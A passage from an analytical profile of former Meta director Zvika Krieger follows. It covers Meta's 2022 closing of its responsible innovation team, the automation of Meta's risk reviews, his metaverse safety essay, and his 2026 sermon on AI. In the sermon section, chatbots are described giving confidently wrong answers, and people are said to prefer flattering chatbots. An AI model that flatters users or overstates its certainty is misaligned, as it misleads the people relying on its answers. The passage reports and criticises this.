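The Wall Street Journal reported on 8 September 2022 that Meta had disbanded the team. Most members would move to other work in the company, but Meta didn't guarantee all of them a job.

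Krieger led the team for about two years and left before it closed. The Journal reported that he left earlier in 2022, according to Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'*. Krieger says his last weeks were at the end of 2021, when he was giving briefings on the metaverse, the network of shared virtual worlds that Meta wanted to build. The two dates could both be right if he finished his work in December and formally left in the new year.

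Meta said the work would continue elsewhere. Its spokesman Eric Porterfield told CNET that it was "more of a priority than ever, not less", as quoted in APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*. He said Meta was moving experts into its most important product areas, and that more people were working on responsible innovation inside product teams than two years before.

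This could be an improvement, because an expert who sits with a product team hears about its plans sooner than a central office that waits for teams to come to it, and Stewart had always wanted teams to make ethical checks part of their routine. But Meta also told the Journal that future work would be more "issue-specific", which in Stewart's comparison means keeping the specialists and losing the general practitioner. That makes it less clear who should notice a harm outside every specialist's area, or weigh privacy against safety when each has its own team.

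Porterfield gave no staff numbers, so nobody outside Meta could check his claim. Meta's treatment of its Responsible AI team, a neighbouring group, is not encouraging. The company moved that team into another division in the summer of 2022 and split it up in late 2023. Its spokesman again promised that the members would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company, according to TweakTown's *Meta dissolves its team focussing on responsible AI development*.

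Krieger blamed the economy. In *After Facebook and Twitter layoffs, dozens of companies, including Warby Parker* (Vanham, Meyer and Murray, 2022), he said that when companies cut spending, "there's a higher bar" for the impact that such teams have to show. The timing is consistent with this. In July 2022 Meta had reported its first fall in revenue since it went public, Mark Zuckerberg had said that teams would shrink, and by September the shares had lost more than half their value since January.

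But cutting two dozen salaries saved very little for a company that was putting $10 billion into the metaverse. Krieger's point about the higher bar is more convincing. If his team did its job well, it prevented harm, which is very hard to measure. A team that can't show numbers is easy to cut in a bad year, even if its work is good. Stewart had seen the difficulty in 2018, when she warned designers against valuing only what they could measure.

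Krieger also pointed out that Meta still had thousands of people working on privacy, hate speech and misinformation, because "no one wants to be on a platform with toxic speech". In other words, the company kept the work it needed to keep its users. But in January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct, and that year it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, according to Meta's *Human rights report* (2026).

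Hemant Taneja, who runs the venture capital firm General Catalyst, told Vanham that companies like Meta hadn't adopted the right governance and business model at the beginning, so their responsible innovation work was "reactive". Taneja had an interest in this view because he chaired a group called Responsible Innovation Labs, and the companies he praised for doing better were in his portfolio.

Taneja was right about the origins of Meta's team. Stewart set it up when Facebook was about 14 years old, and she began her 2018 talk by describing a year of controversies over election interference, privacy and well-being. But a reactive start doesn't explain why Meta closed the team in 2022, after it had spent four years growing and looking ahead at new products. Taneja's explanation works better together with Krieger's. Because the team came late, it was an addition to a business that could run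 without it, so it had little protection when budgets were cut.

### Responsible innovation at Meta in 2026

Meta still uses the phrase, mostly for glasses and headsets. Meta's *Innovative by nature. Responsible by design* lists four principles: never surprise people, provide controls that matter, consider everyone, and put people first. Applin and Flick criticised these same Reality Labs principles. Their practical results include a light on Meta's glasses that shows bystanders when the camera is recording, and a feature that prevents recording if the wearer covers the light. But the principles only cover how to build a product, not whether to build it.

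A product risk and compliance organisation now reviews products under Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy and compliance officer for product. It reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, according to Meta's *Privacy progress update*, and a committee of independent board directors oversees the programme. Krieger's two dozen colleagues could not have held workshops on that scale, so some kind of standard process is unavoidable.

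Meta has automated much of its risk review. In May 2025 Allyn and Bond reported, from internal documents, that AI would soon handle up to 90% of risk assessments, and that human review would no longer be the default. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an instant decision, with a list of risks and requirements. Before launching, the team would confirm that it had met the requirements. Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", but the documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Decisions for users in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

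That October, Meta reportedly laid off more than 100 people from its privacy and risk teams, and Protti told staff that automation meant the company needed fewer roles, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Protti (2026) wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* that by March 2026, AI was doing the first pass in most cases, while experts checked its accuracy and concentrated on new or serious problems. The software also scans proposals and code during development, so it can catch some problems earlier than a review just before launch. Protti wrote of "dramatically better outcomes" but gave no figures for harms prevented or missed.

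Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that automation could reduce duplicated work, as long as people kept checking it. This seems most plausible for rules Meta can state in advance, such as deleting a user's data within a set time. For products the rules don't cover, Meta sends the important decisions to senior experts and turns their answers into new rules.

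The difficulty is recognising those products, which was largely up to the product teams under the 2025 plan. Krieger told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritise privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

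## What has he argued about technology since leaving Meta?

Krieger has led Chochmat HaLev since 2022 and has made most of his public arguments about technology since then as a religious leader. He was in rabbinical school while he worked at Meta. Around 2023 he told Kustanowitz that he didn't intend to call himself a rabbi even after his ordination, because the title had "so much baggage". He has evidently changed his mind, since Chochmat HaLev now lists him as Rabbi Zvika Krieger, with ordinations in the Hasidic and Jewish Renewal traditions.

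The details of his work for technology companies are less clear. Chochmat HaLev's biography names TikTok, Google, Airbnb and Pixar but gives no dates or duties. In a sermon on 6 June 2026, *Parshat Beha’alotcha 2026* (Krieger, 2026), Krieger said he had helped TikTok create a Responsible AI team and advised Pixar on how its films portray AI. He also said he was advising Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and several other companies on subjects he couldn't discuss publicly.

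All of this comes from Krieger himself. Third Act's *General Meeting*, which announces a talk he was due to give in October 2026, calls him a "frequent consultant" to technology companies and the government. But much of it repeats his own biography, so it is hardly a second source. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that Anthropic has been asking religious thinkers for help, which makes his account plausible but doesn't confirm it.

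Chochmat HaLev also says he taught courses on ethical design and social impact technology at Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Rhode Island School of Design. *Rabbi Zvika Krieger*, a biography from ALEPH, the Jewish Renewal organisation where he trained, lists the same three schools. Both sources describe the teaching in the past tense, so he may not be teaching now.

### The case against launching the metaverse first

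Krieger made his most detailed argument about technology in a 2023 essay on the metaverse for Sapir, a Jewish journal. It draws on the briefings he gave Meta's leaders in his last weeks there, just after the company made the metaverse its top priority. He told them that the safety methods they had developed for social media would not be nearly enough, but he doesn't say how they responded.

His first reason was that most interaction in a virtual world happens live. Deleting a threatening Facebook post after an hour at least spares everyone who would have seen it later. But if a stranger corners someone's avatar and shouts abuse, a moderator has nothing to delete afterward and can only punish the stranger.

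Live abuse is also harder to catch. People in virtual worlds mostly talk, and Krieger wrote that speech is much harder to process than text or images, and that harmful images are harder to detect in 3D than in 2D. This part of the argument gets weaker as moderation software improves. The timing problem would remain even with perfect detection, unless the software could cut someone off mid-sentence.

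Krieger also expected bullying, hate speech and harassment to be more traumatic for someone who feels physically present, especially once people wear devices that simulate touch. He cited the Stanford researcher Jeremy Bailenson, who thinks people should understand virtual reality more as "an actual experience" than as a kind of media. Krieger's expectation is plausible, but the essay doesn't cite a study comparing victims of abuse in virtual reality with victims of abuse on ordinary screens.

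His remaining worry was about the companies. According to Krieger, headsets collect data on eye movements, heart rate, muscle tension and body temperature, and would soon collect brain waves too. Companies could use this data to predict and influence what people buy. Better moderation of users wouldn't help with this harm, because the company itself would be causing it. Krieger quotes Bailenson's figure of just under two million recordings of body language in 20 minutes, or roughly 1,600 a second. That figure measures how much a headset collects, but not how much a company can learn from it.

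As evidence that Meta wasn't ready, Krieger cited a test by Emily Baker-White, a BuzzFeed reporter. She used Meta's Horizon tool to build a world called "The Qniverse" and covered its skies with phrases that Meta had promised to remove from its platforms, such as "vaccines cause autism" and a slogan of the QAnon conspiracy theory. Meta's filters didn't catch them. Baker-White had to report the world three times before anyone reviewed it, and the reviewer found no violation of company policy.

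The test covered only one world, but the result is worse for Meta than it had to be to support Krieger's argument. The phrases were written text that stayed in place, so the failure didn't involve live speech. The 3D setting might explain why the filters missed the text, but not why it passed review. The test is therefore good evidence that Meta wasn't applying its existing rules in Horizon, but weaker evidence that virtual worlds are harder to police.

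Krieger concluded that metaverse companies should have to prove their products are safe "before they give open access to users", and that everyone should assume the products are unsafe until then. He thought social media companies had released their products first and were still cleaning up the damage. His proposal would be a much stronger check than his own team at Meta, which could only advise.

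He didn't say what would count as proof, or who would judge it. The drone rules he had promoted for Rwanda also required operators to show that their flights were safe, but the government set the standard and decided whether they met it. Virtual worlds are harder to test in advance than drones. An engineer can estimate the risk of a crash from the aircraft and the route, but the amount of harassment depends on who turns up, which a company can't fully know until it lets people in. Krieger objected only to "open" access, so he may have meant to allow limited trials, but he didn't develop the idea.

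He gave his Jewish readers more specific suggestions. Their organisations could press companies and regulators for safeguards, and join only the virtual worlds that had them. Community leaders could teach parents about the risks, and families could make joint pledges on age limits, as some already do for phones.

### Did safety make Roblox and Fortnite popular?

Product managers and engineers often told Krieger that they wanted the metaverse to be as much like real life as possible. He answered that it should be better than real life, which is full of "toxicity, polarization, and exclusion". In the essay, he argued that children's gaming companies had already come closer to that goal than social media companies had.

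In 2023, Krieger said that Meta's Horizon Worlds had fewer than 200,000 users after its first year, less than half the company's target. He gave reported monthly figures of more than 70 million users for Fortnite and 250 million for Roblox, over a thousand times as many as Horizon.

Krieger argues that gaming companies had to put safety and civility first because they needed parents to let their children in, whereas social media companies had modelled their products on the "town square" and put free expression first. In his view, this made the gaming platforms more pleasant, and millions of adults then chose them too, accepting less freedom of speech in return.

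Most of the gap has simpler explanations. Horizon Worlds required a headset in its first year, while people could play Roblox and Fortnite on devices they already owned. Both were also years older than Horizon, and people came to them to play games with their friends. To separate the effect of safety from these differences, Krieger would need evidence such as a comparison of two headset worlds with different rules or a survey asking people why they left Horizon, but he offers neither.

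His claim that the children's worlds were safer also lacks evidence. The essay contains no rates of harassment or abuse on any of the platforms, and popularity doesn't show that a platform is safe, because a bigger platform gives a predator more children to contact. Krieger wrote that children, the main audience for most virtual worlds, are "at greatest risk in these spaces".

That is hard to reconcile with his praise for the companies that built them. He also wrote that most adults had never experienced the metaverse and knew much less about it than their children did. If parents don't know what happens inside a game, a company can win their approval by looking safe, so the pressure that Krieger credits for companies' good behaviour is much weaker than he suggests.

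His broader point may be right. A company has a reason to prevent abuse if it expects to lose customers over it, and a reason to tolerate it if angry arguments bring in advertising money. But we can't tell from the user figures how much difference these incentives made.

### Tools for framing a decision

Krieger sees his work at Facebook and his work as a rabbi as much the same job. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Search Engine, *What does it feel like to believe in God?*, he said that colleagues jokingly called him Facebook's rabbi and often wanted him to tell them what to do, though he never gave them a straight yes or no.

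His example was end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. It protects people's privacy, but it prevents the company from seeing messages between human traffickers, terrorists or people sharing images of child abuse. Krieger would set out the conflict between privacy and safety and help the team choose deliberately which to put first. He does the same when a congregant asks whether to move her husband, who has dementia, into a nursing home. He helps her see which values are at stake and leaves the decision to her.

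Krieger has a religious argument for working this way, which he discussed in December 2024 with David Zvi Kalman on *Belief in the Future*, a podcast on religion and technology. Kalman leads a research group on Judaism and AI at the Shalom Hartman Institute, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Does Religion Have Wisdom for Tech?* (2025), Krieger told Kalman that Judaism has "incredible tools for framing decisions, but not necessarily for making them". He pointed to the Talmud, a collection of early rabbinic debates that preserves the losing side's opinions.

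Kalman worried that religious groups have often shared their moral compass by "forcing it on other people". Krieger acknowledged the discomfort and answered that Judaism is better at presenting debates than conclusions. He said his job at Facebook had been to help people find their own compass, and that he "wasn't there to give a kosher stamp".

This answers Kalman about Krieger's own practice but is less convincing about Judaism as a whole. Krieger told Search Engine that he grew up around rabbis who constantly told people what to do, and he told Kustanowitz that in some denominations this is the rabbi's job. A tradition can preserve its arguments while its leaders still impose the conclusions. Krieger also told Kalman that religion is valuable as "a social force" that gathers people around shared norms, and norms are conclusions of a sort. His metaverse essay contains many of them, including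 "zero tolerance" for bullying and misinformation in Jewish virtual spaces.

Leaving the decision to someone else also works better in a synagogue than in a company. The woman with the sick husband will live with the consequences of her choice and presumably cares about him. A team deciding on encryption may never meet the people it puts at risk, and its bonuses may not depend on what happens to them. Setting out the values clearly helps a team that wants to choose well, but it adds no reason to wait if the team is set on launching quickly.

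Krieger's work in technology has also influenced his religious work. When he took over at Chochmat HaLev, he put on what he called his "product designer hat" and interviewed 50 to 100 people who found established Jewish institutions uninspiring. Many were lonely working from home, so the community tried out a shared workspace with meditation breaks and a lunchtime discussion of spirituality. Krieger was using design thinking again, and it suits a synagogue better than it suited a plan to fight piracy because the users are easy to find and can say what they want. He told Kustanowitz that Friday night attendance had tripled in a year, to between 200 and 300 people, though part of that increase was probably recovery from the pandemic.

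He also wants religious leaders to experiment with virtual reality, and imagines synagogues lending out headsets. In Sapir he wrote that virtual worlds could let Jews gather by affinity instead of geography, and that they might suit mysticism and meditation better than websites do. He is counting on the same immersion that he expects to make abuse more traumatic. He also predicted that a "metaverse outpost" would soon be as common as a website, a bold forecast given his own figures for Horizon Worlds.

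### AI and the appeal of certainty

Krieger's fullest public statement on generative AI is his June 2026 sermon. Pope Leo XIV had just released an encyclical (an official document of Catholic teaching) on AI, and people were asking Krieger whether Judaism had a position. He said that Judaism has no single position on anything because it has no central authority. His own view was that one of AI's "most pernicious harms" is that it subtly pushes people toward certainty.

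He began with Google search, which used to return a list of sources, usually with a range of views, and left the user to work out an answer. ChatGPT and Claude give the answer in a confident voice. People find the confidence a relief, so they come to value it whether or not the answer is true. Krieger called this "trading accuracy for certainty". He thought AI was a symptom of a culture that prizes having all the answers, and that it was also making that culture worse.

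Krieger gave two examples. ChatGPT recommended a dishwasher to him partly for its stainless steel tub, but he looked the model up on Google and found that the tub was plastic. ChatGPT then apologised and told him not to buy it. The second example came from Brian Fuller, a former colleague who, Krieger said, had written the policies for Meta's AI tools. Google's Gemini advised Fuller to keep a lawnmower battery charger in an indoor closet. Just before plugging it in, Fuller switched to the paid version to ask one last question, and it told him to stop because charging the battery could fill the closet with explosive hydrogen.

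Both stories are good evidence that chatbots can give wrong answers in a confident tone, but weaker evidence that AI makes people more certain, since both men kept checking. Fuller's warning even came from a better version of the same AI. Comparing how often people check a chatbot's answer with how often they check a page they found through a search would be a better test of Krieger's claim.

The two chatbots that failed also belong to competitors of Anthropic, which Krieger says he advises. He disclosed this role near the start of the sermon and included Anthropic's Claude among the tools that give overconfident answers, but listeners might still want to keep the role in mind.

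Krieger's remedy was to practise not knowing. In the week's Torah reading, God leads the Israelites through the desert in a cloud that stops and moves on without warning. Krieger took the cloud as a lesson in living with uncertainty, and had the congregation say "I don't know" louder and louder. This may well help someone who is grieving or unsure about a job, but it wouldn't have helped Fuller, who needed to know whether the closet was safe.

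He addressed all of this advice to users, which is surprising for a former director of responsible innovation. He said that companies engineer the confident voice, but he didn't ask them to change it, for example by having a chatbot indicate its confidence level or show where sources disagree.

He briefly listed other worries without ranking them or arguing for them: AI's environmental impact, job losses (which he had already raised in 2016), racial bias, a "flattening effect" on art, and people choosing flattering chatbots over the friction of real relationships.

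Krieger also called AI "the perfect God for this age of certainty". The philosopher Carissa Véliz told Scientific American that religious language about AI worries her because it can encourage a tribal mentality that is hard to reason with and give leaders "more leverage to inspire obedience". Her concern about obedience hardly applies to Krieger, who was using the language to make people trust AI less. Her concern about tribal thinking does apply, because calling a chatbot a false god doesn't help anyone work out when its answers are reliable.

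Krieger appears to have said nothing substantial in public about how governments should regulate AI or whether people could lose control of it. Third Act, which organises Americans over 60, advertised his October talk as a conversation about AI, democracy and spirituality before the 2026 elections, but the announcement does not include his views.
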